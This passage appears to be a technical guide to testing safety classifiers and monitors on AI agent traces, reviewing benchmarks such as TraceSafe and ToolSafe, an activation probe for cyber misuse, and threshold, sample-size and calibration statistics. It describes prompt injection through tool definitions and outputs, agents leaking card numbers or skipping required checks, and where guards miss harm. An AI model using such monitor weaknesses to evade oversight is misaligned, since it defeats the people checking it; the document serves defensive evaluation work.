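The agent has published ten customers' card numbers. The request and the reply are harmless, the manager asked for the lookup, and the last call contains no alarming words. To detect the harm, a classifier has to combine the card numbers in the records, the missing audience setting in the last call, and the public default in the tool definition.

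### Safe traces with one altered step

In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether guards can find a single bad step. They had five models carry out tool-use tasks from a public benchmark and kept only the runs without mistakes. A program then looked for steps where a particular fault would be plausible and inserted it there. A language model sometimes supplied the wording, such as an invented argument value, but fixed code made the edit, so the researchers knew which step was wrong. Each altered trace ends at that step, because the test measures whether a guard would stop the call before it runs.

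The benchmark has over 1,000 traces covering 12 types of risk, about 90 per type. Two types are instructions planted in a tool's definition or in its output. Three are leaks of personal details, access keys or internal data. Five are tool calls with no proper basis, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist. The last two are faulty tools, such as one whose description contradicts what it does.

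Chen and colleagues tested 13 general models as judges and seven specialised guards. They asked for a yes-or-no verdict, first without a list of the risks and then with one. The table shows the share of traces that each of eight systems flagged. The figures for unsafe traces are averages of the 12 published category rates, because the paper's own averages appear to include the safe traces.

| System | Kind | Unsafe, no list | Safe, no list | Unsafe, with list | Safe, with list |
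|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Guard model | 14% | 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | Guard model | 7% | 1% | 30% | 14% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Guard model | 4% | 1% | | |
| Google Cloud's guardrail | Specialised service | 91% | 80% | | |
| gpt-oss-120b | Judge | 53% | 35% | 70% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Judge | 73% | 61% | 92% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Judge | 78% | 76% | 89% | 81% |
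| Qwen3-14B | Judge | 88% | 86% | 92% | 90% |

None of these systems would be usable. The guard models missed most of the unsafe traces, and most of the judges flagged most of the safe ones. Even gpt-oss-120b, which was best at telling safe traces from unsafe ones, was right on average about 63% of the time with the list, compared with 50% for guessing.

Llama Guard 3 flagged every trace in which the agent passed on a user's personal details, and 35% of those that leaked an access key. It flagged less than 7% of the traces for each of the other ten types of risk, including both kinds of planted instruction. Some of those misses are reasonable, since few safety policies would treat a software fault such as a missing data type in a tool definition as harmful. But even when the test is restricted to planted instructions and leaks, recall rises only to 28% for Llama Guard 3 and 9% for Qwen3Guard-8B.

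The paper concludes that general models consistently beat specialised guards on traces. The yes-or-no results don't support this, since Llama Guard 3 separated safe from unsafe traces about as well as Gemini 3 Flash and better than GPT-5.4 mini. The claim rests more on a test in which models chose between "benign" and four groups of risk, which most of the guards could not take because their output format is fixed. Qwen3-14B had flagged 86% of the safe traces when asked for a yes or no, but on this test it classified 84% of safe traces and 83% of unsafe ones correctly. GPT-5 mini, however, went from flagging nearly everything to catching about 10% of the unsafe traces. A developer who uses a judge on traces should therefore test several forms of the question.

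### What the correlation with structured data can show

Chen and colleagues also compared scores on their benchmark with scores on tests of other skills. The strongest correlation was with a test of spotting errors in text written from structured data. It was 0.79 in the paper's abstract and 0.80 in its main text, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.63 with a coding benchmark and only 0.05 with resistance to jailbreaks. The researchers conclude that the main obstacle is reading structured data rather than recognising harm.

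Correlations across so few models are imprecise. If they cover the 13 general models, the 95% interval is about 0.42 to 0.93 for the correlation of 0.79 and about −0.52 to 0.59 for the correlation of 0.05, so a moderate link with jailbreak resistance is still possible. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because five of the 13 are Qwen models and related models tend to have similar strengths.

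The correlation also can't show that better reading of data causes better detection, because newer models might be better at both. A more direct test would be to rewrite each trace in plain sentences with the same facts and run the same guard on both versions. If recall rose sharply on the plain version, the format would be the likely cause of the missed detections. The low correlation with jailbreak scores does show that a good jailbreak score can't replace a test on traces.

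### Guards trained on chat and guards trained on agents' work

If unfamiliar format is the problem, guards trained on agent traces should do better than guards that weren't. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds on 7,188 tool calls. For each call, the guard received the user's request and everything the agent had done so far, and had to judge the call before it ran. The calls came from three existing collections. In AgentHarm, the user asks for something harmful. ASB has planted instructions and harmful tools, and AgentDojo has planted instructions that interrupt ordinary tasks.

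Each cell gives recall and then the false positive rate, calculated from the published accuracy, recall and counts. Calls labelled "controversial" count as unsafe.

| Guard | Trained for | AgentHarm | ASB | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Chat | 81%, 18% | 15%, 8% | 22%, 4% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Chat | 85%, 31% | 8%, 3% | 2%, 1% |
| ShieldAgent-THU | Agents | 96%, 91% | 52%, 37% | 97%, 54% |
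| Safiron | Agents' plans | 32%, 17% | 33%, 31% | 56%, 23% |
| TS-Guard | Agents | 97%, 46% | 94%, 4% | 89%, 7% |
| GPT-4o | General use, as a judge | 96%, 78% | 60%, 29% | 100%, 62% |

The chat-trained guards caught most unsafe calls when the user had asked for something harmful, because the harm was visible in ordinary chat text. But they missed at least 78% of unsafe calls when the harm came from a tool or from planted text. A developer who tested them only on harmful requests to agents would not have found this weakness.

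Training classifiers on agents' work didn't reliably help. ShieldAgent-THU's F1 score of 83% on AgentHarm looks respectable, but it flagged 91% of the harmless calls there. Safiron was built to check an agent's plan before the agent starts, so single calls were partly unfamiliar to it too.

Mou and colleagues' TS-Guard performed by far the best overall. But its training data included other parts of ASB, so its ASB score is weak evidence of how well it works on unfamiliar traces. AgentDojo is a better test because the training data included none of it. TS-Guard also flagged nearly half of the harmless calls in AgentHarm, which is not apparent from its F1 of 90%. These calls may often be innocent steps, such as a search, towards a harmful goal, and a guard that has already seen the harmful request could reasonably flag them.

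*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, tests whole traces instead of single calls. Its benchmark, ATBench, has 250 safe and 250 unsafe traces, averaging nine turns. Some of the safe traces contain an attack that the agent recognises and ignores, so a guard that flags every planted instruction would misclassify them. Four AI models labelled the traces, then people checked the 227 on which the models disagreed and a fifth of the rest.

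Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, ran a range of guards on ATBench:

| System | Trained for | F1 on ATBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Chat | 7.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | Chat | 8.3 |
| PolicyGuard-4B | Policy violations | 7.1 |
| DynaGuard-4B | Written policies | 60.5 |
| AgentDoG-4B | Agent traces | 71.1 |
| UniGuard-0.6B | Several formats | 66.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General use | 61.9 |
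| GPT-5.2 | General use | 66.5 |
| Flagging everything | | about 67 |

The last row is calculated from the even split between safe and unsafe traces. Llama Guard 3's score implies it caught about one unsafe trace in 25. The systems with scores in the sixties clearly miss fewer unsafe traces, but F1 can't show whether they distinguish safe traces from unsafe ones or just flag most of them. Only AgentDoG-4B scored higher than a guard that flags everything.

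AgentDoG also had an advantage on ATBench, because the same process generated both its training traces and the benchmark's, giving them a similar style. ATBench does test it on new tools, since none of the benchmark's tools appear in its training data. A company's own logs would differ from the training data in both tools and style.

### Training on one case in several formats

Pham and colleagues trained UniGuard to give the same verdict on a case whatever its format. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and had a language model rewrite each as a longer conversation, an agent trace and a trace of several agents working together. They kept the original prompts and replies too. Starting from the smallest Qwen3Guard model, they then trained for three things at once:

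1. The right label for each version.
2. Similar internal representations for versions of the same case, and different ones for different cases.
3. Confidence that matches how consistently the model is right across the versions, with a larger penalty for being too sure than for being too cautious.

F1 on ATBench rose from 9.8 to 66.4. Training on the new data only to predict the correct labels raised it to 46.7, so more than half of the gain required no special method. The second training goal accounted for nearly all the rest.

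The third goal barely affected F1 but made the model's confidence match its accuracy much more closely. Expected calibration error measures the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. On ATBench, it was 49 points for the original model, 26 for UniGuard without the third goal, and 8 with it. This matters in a cascade, which uses the first classifier's confidence to identify uncertain cases. Learning the new formats had little effect on performance with ordinary prompts and replies, where F1 fell by an average of 0.35 points across eight tests.

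Pham and colleagues claim only that UniGuard handles new formats, not new tools, new policies, new kinds of harm, or failures that arise only when several agents interact. They also warn that synthetic traces may be simpler than real ones. The method rewrites cases in which the harm already existed as a prompt or reply, so it may not train a guard to detect harms that exist only in a sequence of actions, like the published card numbers.

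### Scoring each step or the whole trace

A classifier's scores on *ToolSafe* and ATBench aren't comparable, because *ToolSafe* requires a verdict on every tool call and ATBench requires only one on the finished trace. ATBench counts a trace as unsafe if at least one step in it is unsafe. *AgentDoG* points out that earlier guard models mainly judge the last message of a conversation, and that message can look harmless even after a harmful action. Some of Llama Guard 3's misses on ATBench may therefore come from judging only the final reply. Running it after every turn would show how many.

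The obvious way to turn step verdicts into a trace verdict is to flag the trace if any step is flagged. But false alarms then add up over harmless steps, as they do over tokens in a probe that takes the highest score. If a classifier flags a share *a* of harmless steps, and its errors are independent, then for a harmless trace of *n* steps

chance of a false alarm = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

If *a* is 1%, the chance of at least one false flag is 5% for five steps, 18% for 20 steps and 63% for 100 steps. To keep that chance at 5% for 100 steps, the classifier could flag at most about one harmless step in 2,000.

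Recall per trace rises in the same way. A classifier that catches 60% of harmful steps would flag 94% of traces with three such steps. That figure includes traces in which it caught only the third step, by which time the agent may already have deleted files or sent money. A developer who wants to stop harm therefore also needs to know at which step the classifier first flags the trace.

A classifier that reads the finished trace once can connect distant steps and has only one chance to raise a false alarm. This suits audits, but the verdict comes too late to prevent a harmful action. A live system can connect each call to earlier steps and still block it by rereading the growing trace before the call runs, as in *ToolSafe*. Rereading takes more compute as the trace gets longer, and each check adds another chance of a false alarm.

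Mou and colleagues also ran a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo tasks with planted instructions, and compared two responses to a flag from TS-Guard.

| Response to a flag | Planted tasks carried out | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| Stop the agent | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| Tell the agent why the call looks unsafe and let it continue | 1.2% | 42.8% |

Ending the run and giving the agent an explanation each prevented almost the same amount of harm, but the agent finished twice as many of the users' tasks when it received an explanation. A developer whose system can explain can therefore accept more false alarms than one whose system ends the run.

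### Harm from a missing step

An agent can cause harm by leaving out a step. *AgentDoG* lists this failure as omitting a required action or failing to act when necessary. Suppose a support agent must confirm a caller's identity before it resets a password. If it skips the check, the trace contains a request, a reset and a polite reply, all of which also appear in correct traces.

A classifier that sees one step at a time can't detect a missing step. One that sees the whole history can, but only if it also has the written procedure, because the trace doesn't show that a check was required. Omissions are also hard to label. If a trace counts as unsafe only when one of its steps is unsafe, annotators have to attach the omission to a later step, such as the reset. If the missing step should have come last, as when an agent updates a prescription and never sends the allergy warning, there is no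 later step to label, and only a review of the finished trace can find the omission.

A developer can test whether a classifier detects omissions by deleting a required step from each of several correct traces, along with every later mention of that step. For each trace edited this way, the developer should also delete an optional step from another correct trace. A classifier that flags both has learned to flag any missing step rather than check whether the procedure requires it.

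### Reflection AI's cyber probe

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI report much better results from an activation probe trained on long agent traces. The probe reads the activations of Beam, the company's own model. It updates a small memory at every token, so each score depends on earlier tokens as well as the current one. Running the probe on an extra graphics processor slowed Beam's output by only 0.6% with 64 users at once.

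The training data has over a million labelled segments from about 52,000 conversations. A segment is one request, action or explanation. The test set has 6,282 further traces. The researchers compared the probe with three general models as judges, including Kimi K3, a large Chinese open-weight model. They set each system's thresholds so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless traces in separate validation data, then repeated the comparison with a limit of 1%. These are the shares that each system flagged:

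| What was tested | Probe, 5% limit | Kimi K3, 5% limit | Probe, 1% limit | Kimi K3, 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful segments | 93.1% | 72.7% | 65.0% | 27.7% |
| Harmless segments | 10.8% | 7.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Harmful traces | 94.1% | 92.6% | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| Harmless traces | 5.4% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Harmful single requests | 78.7% | 75.5% | 67.6% | 57.6% |
| Harmless single requests | 5.7% | 2.9% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
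| Harmless coding sessions | 0.56% | 0.03% | 0.09% | 0.00% |

At the 5% limit, the probe caught 20 percentage points more of the harmful segments than Kimi K3, but found something wrong in only 1.5 points more of the harmful traces. Kimi K3 was weakest on the agent's own behaviour, where it caught 67.5% of harmful segments, compared with 84.9% of harmful requests. The probe caught 92.4% and 94.7%. The two are close at this limit for an audit that only needs to find bad traces, but the probe seems clearly better for stopping an agent at the right moment.

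Even so, the probe's first flag often came late. Across 2,828 harmful traces, the first flag fell on the first harmful segment in 56%, on a later segment in 28% and on an earlier one in 10%. The probe flagged nothing in the remaining 6%. The 94% trace recall therefore includes many traces that the probe flagged only after some harm had happened.

The probe flagged 0.8% of segments in harmless traces, and the published rates imply about 13 segments per trace. If its errors were independent, about 10% of harmless traces would have false alarms, but the probe flagged 5.4%. Its errors evidently cluster in the same traces, so a developer should measure the rate per trace directly instead of calculating it from the rate per segment.

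To compare ways of labelling training data, the researchers trained matched probes on segment labels and on a single label for each trace. They measured AUC at false positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that guessing scores 0.5. For harmful requests, the probe trained on segment labels scored 0.90 and the one trained on trace labels scored 0.64. For whole traces, the probe trained on trace labels did slightly better, scoring 0.958 against 0.947. These results support labelling data at the level where the classifier will act.

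### Where the probe's lead shrinks

The test favours the probe in two ways. First, a language model segmented and labelled both the training and the test conversations, using many calls and a detailed set of policy questions, so the probe could learn that model's labelling patterns, including its mistakes. Second, the judges had the same policy but only one call per segment, with little reasoning. The researchers also checked by hand some of the probe's apparent false alarms within harmful traces. Many seemed to be harmful text that the labelling model had missed, but the researchers did not correct the labels.

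On single requests, which are unlike the long traces in its training data, the probe loses its lead over the judges at low false positive rates, which matter most. Alfano and colleagues tested them on 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless requests from CyberSecEval, a public benchmark. The probe's AUC over all false positive rates was 0.962, slightly higher than any judge's. Over rates up to 10%, it scored 0.867 on the rescaled measure, below the three judges, which scored between 0.877 and 0.893. In the table, the probe catches more of the harmful requests, but only because it also flags more harmless ones.

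The probe performed worse on traces from real deployment than on the company's synthetic data. With the thresholds fixed at the 1% limit, it caught 72.7% of harmful deployment traces and 92.1% of harmful synthetic ones. At the 5% limit, these rates were closer, at 92.5% and 97.8%, but the probe also flagged 6.9% of harmless deployment traces, compared with 2.5% of harmless synthetic ones.

Including data from real use in training closed much of this gap. A probe trained only on synthetic traces scored 0.94 on new synthetic traces and 0.70 on deployment and vendor traces, again on the rescaled AUC. A probe trained on about the same number of segments from all the sources scored 0.93 and 0.84. It made little difference whether the tools in the synthetic training traces had really run or a language model had made up their output. Realistic requests and tasks seem to matter more than working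 tools, although the two experiments used different data.

At the 5% limit, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary, harmless coding sessions, some with over a million tokens. This is about a tenth of its rate on the main test set, where the harmless traces were deliberately difficult. The judges flagged at most 0.09%, but they read each session as a whole, while the probe could raise an alarm at any token.

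Alfano and colleagues also replayed 1,282 recorded attacks that had got past Beam's own safeguards. The probe flagged 93% of them by the end of the harmful reply. But the attackers had no chance to adapt to the probe.

### A test plan for agent traces

The classifier should run in these tests exactly as it will after release, with the same log format, tool definitions, history and length limit. Some of the records should come from real use, and people should label a sample of them, even if a language model labels the rest.

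1. **Single steps.** Take correct traces from the product's own agent and alter one step in each, using code to make the edit. Cover every kind of harm in the policy, including planted instructions, leaks and risky arguments. For each altered trace, include the original cut off at the same point, so that length doesn't give away the answer. Add hard negatives, such as traces in which the agent notices a planted instruction and ignores it. Report each type of risk separately, because Llama Guard 3's recall in *TraceSafe* ranged from 0% to 100%.

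2. **Whole traces.** Include harm that appears only when two or more steps are combined, and traces with a required step deleted. Record when the first flag comes, as in the multi-turn test, and count separately the traces that the classifier flags only after the harmful action has run. Report false positives per step and per trace.

3. **New tools.** Hold out whole families of tools, such as everything from one supplier, so that no similar definitions remain in training. Then rename the fields and change the log format without changing what happens. If verdicts change, the classifier depends on the format. Harmless traces with new tools matter as much as harmful ones, as the false alarms on APIGen-MT's tool records showed.

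4. **Long harmless sessions.** Run the classifier on complete sessions from ordinary work and group the false positive rates by length. Include a separate set from people whose legitimate work looks suspicious, such as security engineers. Then insert harmful steps at several points in some of these sessions, as in the test with long code files, because length alone can defeat a simple probe. The *TraceSafe* finding that guards do no worse on longer traces is little comfort here, because most of its traces were only a few thousand words long. Alfano and colleagues found that both the probe and the judges became less accurate as more text came before a segment, although few of their traces were long enough to measure this well beyond 128,000 tokens.

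## Setting thresholds, sample sizes and pass marks

Suppose a test set has 9,500 harmful prompts in English and 500 in Swahili, and a classifier catches 92% of the English ones but only 45% of the Swahili ones. Its overall recall is

(9,500 × 0.92 + 500 × 0.45) / 10,000 = 8,965 / 10,000, or 89.7%

Even if the classifier caught no Swahili prompts, its overall recall would be 87.4%. Overall recall mostly reflects how many English prompts the developer happened to collect, so a release report should also give recall on the worst slice.

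The worst slice's score can also mislead, because the lowest of many scores is likely to be low partly by chance. If a classifier's true recall is 90% on each of 20 slices of 50 harmful items, the lowest observed recall will typically be about 82%. The developer should retest the worst slice on new items before concluding that the classifier is weak there.

### How many items a slice needs

A 95% confidence interval shows how far chance in the choice of test items could have moved a result. The Wilson interval works well for recall and false positive rates, including those near 0% or 100%:

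interval = [ p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

*p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of items and *z* is 1.96. If a classifier catches 90 of 100 harmful items, the formula gives (0.919 ± 0.062) / 1.038, or about 83% to 94%.

When there are no misses, a simpler formula gives the highest miss rate that the result still allows with 95% confidence:

highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

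With no misses in 60 items, the true miss rate could still be about 5%.

The same reasoning gives the number of items needed to support a claim with 95% confidence. In this table, an "error" is a miss when the claim is about recall and a false alarm when the claim is about false positives.

| Claim | Items needed with no errors | With 2 errors | With 5 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of at least 90% | 29 | 61 | 103 |
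| Recall of at least 95% | 59 | 124 | 208 |
| Recall of at least 99%, or false positive rate of at most 1% | 299 | 628 | 1,049 |
| False positive rate of at most 0.1% | 2,995 | about 6,300 | about 10,500 |

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) found that 25 labelled examples from a new domain could not certify an error rate of 10%, even with no errors. The first column explains why, as the formula gives 11.3% for 25 items.

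These are minimums, and a good classifier can fail such a test. If the pass mark is at most five misses in 208 items, which supports a recall of 95%, a classifier with a true recall of 97% would pass only about 41% of the time. A developer who expects a result near the pass mark needs a much larger slice.

For an estimate instead of a pass mark, the approximate number of items is

n = z² · p(1 − p) / m²

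where *m* is the margin of error. Measuring a recall of about 90% to within 5 points takes 139 harmful items, and to within 2 points takes 865.

All these formulas assume independent items. Five rewrites of one scenario tell the developer less than five separate scenarios, because the classifier will often treat them alike. If each scenario has *k* versions and the correlation between their results is ρ, then

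effective number of items = n / ( 1 + (k − 1)ρ )

Suppose a test has 300 prompts, made from five versions of each of 60 scenarios. If results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the test is only as precise as one with 100 independent prompts. A developer who doesn't know the correlation can resample whole scenarios thousands of times, recompute recall each time, and take the range of the middle 95% of results. Alfano and colleagues did something similar with groups of related agent traces.

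### When harm is rare

Test sets usually contain far more harm than live traffic does. In eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or misbehaving agents, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. Because precision depends on that share, a developer should recalculate it for live traffic:

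precision = πR / ( πR + (1 − π)F )

where π is the share of traffic that is harmful, *R* is recall and *F* is the false positive rate. Take a service that receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful, with a false positive rate of 1%. The table compares a recall of 90% with one of 39%.

| | Recall 90% | Recall 39% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged | 90 | 39 |
| Harmful requests missed | 10 | 61 |
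| Harmless requests flagged | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| All flags | 10,089 | 10,038 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 0.4% |

The number of missed requests rises sixfold, but total flags fall by only half a percent. A team that monitors the volume of flags would not notice the change. To detect it, the team would need new harmful test items or people to review a sample of unflagged traffic.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which concerns tools that predict violent reoffending, expresses the limit as how many times more likely a tool must be to flag a true case than a false one. If 1% of cases are true, this ratio must be at least 99 for half the flags to be correct. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, it must be at least 9,999. With 90% recall, that means a false positive rate of at most 0.009%, and proving such a rate would take about 33,000 harmless items with no false alarms. Few single classifiers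 will manage this, so a flag on rare harm should usually lead to a second check before any drastic action against the user.

Precision also depends on the kind of harmless traffic. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested had an AUC of 0.879. With attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each real one. Precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% when only the proportion of hard negatives among the harmless sessions changed.

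A pass mark that includes precision therefore has to state the assumed share of harmful cases. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict unethical actions before they happen, counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of harmful cases and has a precision of at least 70% when 8% of cases are harmful. A monitor that just meets both marks has a false positive rate of 2.8%. If only one case in 10,000 were harmful, the same monitor's precision would be 0.3%.

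The developer also has to estimate how common harm is, which is difficult for the same reason. Suppose a language model labels a random sample of traffic in which 0.01% of requests are harmful, with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It will label about 0.109% as harmful, eleven times the true share. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses a standard correction:

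true share = ( measured share − F ) / ( R − F )

In this example, the correction recovers the true share of 0.01%. But if the developer had estimated the labelling model's false positive rate as 0.09% instead of 0.1%, the corrected share would be about 0.02%, twice the true share. When harm is very rare, a developer can often justify reporting only an upper limit on its share.

### Thresholds that give a different rate on new traffic

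To set a threshold for a 5% false positive rate, a developer scores a set of harmless texts and picks the value that 5% of them exceed. With 1,000 texts, 50 score above the threshold. A target of 0.1% would leave only one text above it, so low targets need very large sets of harmless texts. These sets need to be separate from the final test.

This procedure guarantees little when the traffic changes. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, the set of tidy instructions used in several earlier tests. They then applied them to harmless prompts from real chatbot users. One detector, MTK, flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of these prompts, depending on the language model whose internal states it read. The random choice of 200 prompts could explain a rate of up to about 9%. Setting MTK's threshold on 200 real-user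 prompts instead gave lower rates, so the kind of prompt mattered more than the number.

The next table shows their results for a simple activation probe on four older chat models. Recall is the average over 12 families of published jailbreaks. The first two result columns use the threshold from Dolly, and the last two use thresholds that the team reset on real users' prompts.

| Model | AUC | False positive rate, Dolly threshold | Recall, Dolly threshold | Recall, reset for 5% | Recall, reset for 1% |
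|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.950 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.938 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.881 | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.889 | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% | 18.8% |

On Llama-2, a developer who tested false positives only on Dolly would have reported 95% recall at a 5% false positive rate. On real traffic, the probe could achieve either that recall or that false positive rate, but not both. Dolly prompts were also in the probe's training data, which probably widened the gap between the results on Dolly and on real traffic.

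A small change in the threshold can greatly change recall. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11% of one family of jailbreaks when it flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and all of them when it flagged 7.6%. A report should give recall at two or three thresholds around the chosen one.

A good confidence interval on the old data doesn't guarantee a low false positive rate on new kinds of text. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a guardrail based on text similarity flagged none of 192 harmless replies from either of two models, which by the rule above suggests a false positive rate of at most about 1.6%. After the request templates and source formats changed, it flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model (7.8%) and 69 of 192 from the other (35.9%). Reflection AI's probe also varied by source. With a threshold set for a 5% false positive rate, it flagged between 0.56% and 19.3% of harmless records.

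A threshold set on one dataset can be too loose or too strict for another. *SCOPE* (2026) studied language models that judge which of two answers is better, with thresholds meant to keep error rates at or below 10%. Thresholds set on an easy benchmark gave error rates of up to 20% on harder ones. Thresholds set on harder benchmarks kept error rates between 3.5% and 6.7% on the easy one, but the judges left more cases undecided than necessary.

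### One threshold or one for each slice

*Gate AI* (2026) describes a simple check on whether one threshold suits all traffic. The developer picks a global threshold for the target false positive rate, then separately finds the threshold that would give each source that same rate. If these thresholds are close together, a single threshold is probably enough.

If they are far apart, the developer can set a threshold for each slice. In this invented example, the classifier from the start of the section gives lower scores to Swahili text, and 95% of harmless traffic is in English.

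| Thresholds | English recall | English false positive rate | Swahili recall | Swahili false positive rate | Overall false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for both | 92% | 0.8% | 45% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.3 for both | 97% | 4.0% | 75% | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| 0.5 for English, 0.3 for Swahili | 92% | 0.8% | 75% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

Setting a separate threshold for each language recovers much of the lost recall in Swahili without adding false alarms in English. It can't fix a classifier that ranks Swahili prompts badly. At a false positive rate of 0.8%, this classifier still misses a quarter of harmful Swahili prompts, and catching them at that rate would require a better classifier.

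*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) found this kind of imbalance in a hate-speech classifier with one fixed threshold. Depending on the language, the classifier flagged 39% to 62% of harmless test cases and missed 19% to 54% of veiled hate speech.

Each extra threshold needs its own labelled data. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial services that sort users' requests by purpose, in 51 languages. The statistics are the same as for safety classification, although the task is different. They fitted a threshold for each language so that at most 5% of the automatic decisions would be wrong, then checked it on new items. The average error rate was close to 5%, but about half of the thresholds had error rates above 5%, as expected when thresholds are fitted to meet the target exactly. The developer should instead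 require the upper end of the error rate's confidence interval to meet the target. When Yao and colleagues used a similarly strict test, more than half of the thresholds passed only with 300 or more labels per language, and only on two of the three services.

The live system also has to recognise the slice before it can apply the right threshold. Input length and the presence of tool calls are easy to read from the request. Language detectors take little compute but make mistakes on short or mixed-language messages. Genre is harder to detect and usually requires another classifier, which can also fail on unfamiliar text. If the language detector recognises 90% of harmful Swahili prompts and treats the rest as English, recall on those prompts falls from 75% to 72% (0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 45%). The final test should therefore run the slice detector and the classifier together. The developer also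 needs a default threshold for text that fits no slice, and should be wary of setting a lenient threshold for a slice that users can easily imitate, such as fiction.

### What calibration adds

To calculate expected calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, a developer sorts verdicts into bins by confidence:

expected calibration error = Σ ( n_b / N ) · | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

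Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 verdicts. On 800 of them, its average confidence is 98% and it is right 85% of the time. On the other 200, its confidence is 70% and it is right 65% of the time. Its calibration error is 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 5, or 11.4 percentage points.

Guard models are often poorly calibrated, and their calibration error varies with the data. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 datasets. WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error on prompts, 14.4 points, but its error ranged from 4.4 to 33.8 points across datasets. Most of the models examined closely gave the majority of their verdicts with over 90% confidence. Newer guard models still have sizeable errors. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, report average errors of 13.8 points for Qwen3Guard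 and 8.8 for their own model, LLaDA-Guard, on benchmarks held out from LLaDA-Guard's training.

Poor calibration can make a good classifier look bad at the default threshold of 0.5. On ToxicChat, Lek and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard-8B had a higher AUPRC than NemoGuard (89.8 versus 82.0) but a lower F1 (68.9 versus 76.8). Qwen3Guard ranked the prompts better, so a different threshold would probably have given it the higher F1. Tasawong and colleagues found that F1 for ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B peaked at a threshold of about 0.1. Buyers should therefore set each classifier's threshold on their own traffic before comparing products.

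Some classifiers produce so few distinct scores that there is almost no room to adjust the threshold. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of the scores from a guard model that reasons before answering were practically 0 or 1. At a false positive rate of 1%, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall. Scores in whole numbers cause a milder form of this problem. With false positives limited to 1%, Kimi K3 flagged 23 of the 3,846 harmless validation traces used by Alfano and colleagues, while their probe flagged 38. Many traces had the same score, so the next lower threshold would have taken Kimi K3 over the limit.

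Temperature scaling, the usual fix, divides the classifier's raw score by a constant fitted on labelled data before converting it to a probability. In the same paper on reasoning guards, this cut a simpler model's calibration error from 4.3 to 1.5 points. Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't improve recall at a given false positive rate. It mainly helps a cascade or a human review queue. Pham and colleagues found that their model would have passed most cases on for review without the part of its training that corrects confidence.

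Calibration fitted on one kind of text may not hold on another. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained separate models to predict whether a guard's verdict was right. On unfamiliar datasets, even the best-calibrated model had a calibration error of 20.6 points, although the models still ranked verdicts well by how likely they were to be right. A developer can therefore use confidence scores to help decide which cases people review first, but shouldn't read 95% confidence on unfamiliar text as a 5% chance of error.

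### Weighing misses against false alarms

To choose between thresholds, the developer has to say how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss. Return to the service with 100 harmful requests in a million, and compare two thresholds:

| | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold: recall 90%, false positive rate 1% | 10 | 9,999 |
| Higher threshold: recall 70%, false positive rate 0.1% | 30 | 1,000 |

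The lower threshold prevents 20 misses but adds 8,999 false alarms, about 450 for each miss prevented. It is the better choice only if one miss does more harm than 450 false alarms. That is plausible when the classifier detects requests for help with biological weapons and a flag just sends the request to a second model. It is implausible for mild insults if a flag ends an agent's run.

With well-calibrated scores, the same judgement gives the threshold directly:

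flag if probability of harm > cost of a false alarm / ( cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss )

If a miss is 450 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 1/451, or about 0.2%. The default of 0.5 would be right only if the two errors were equally bad.

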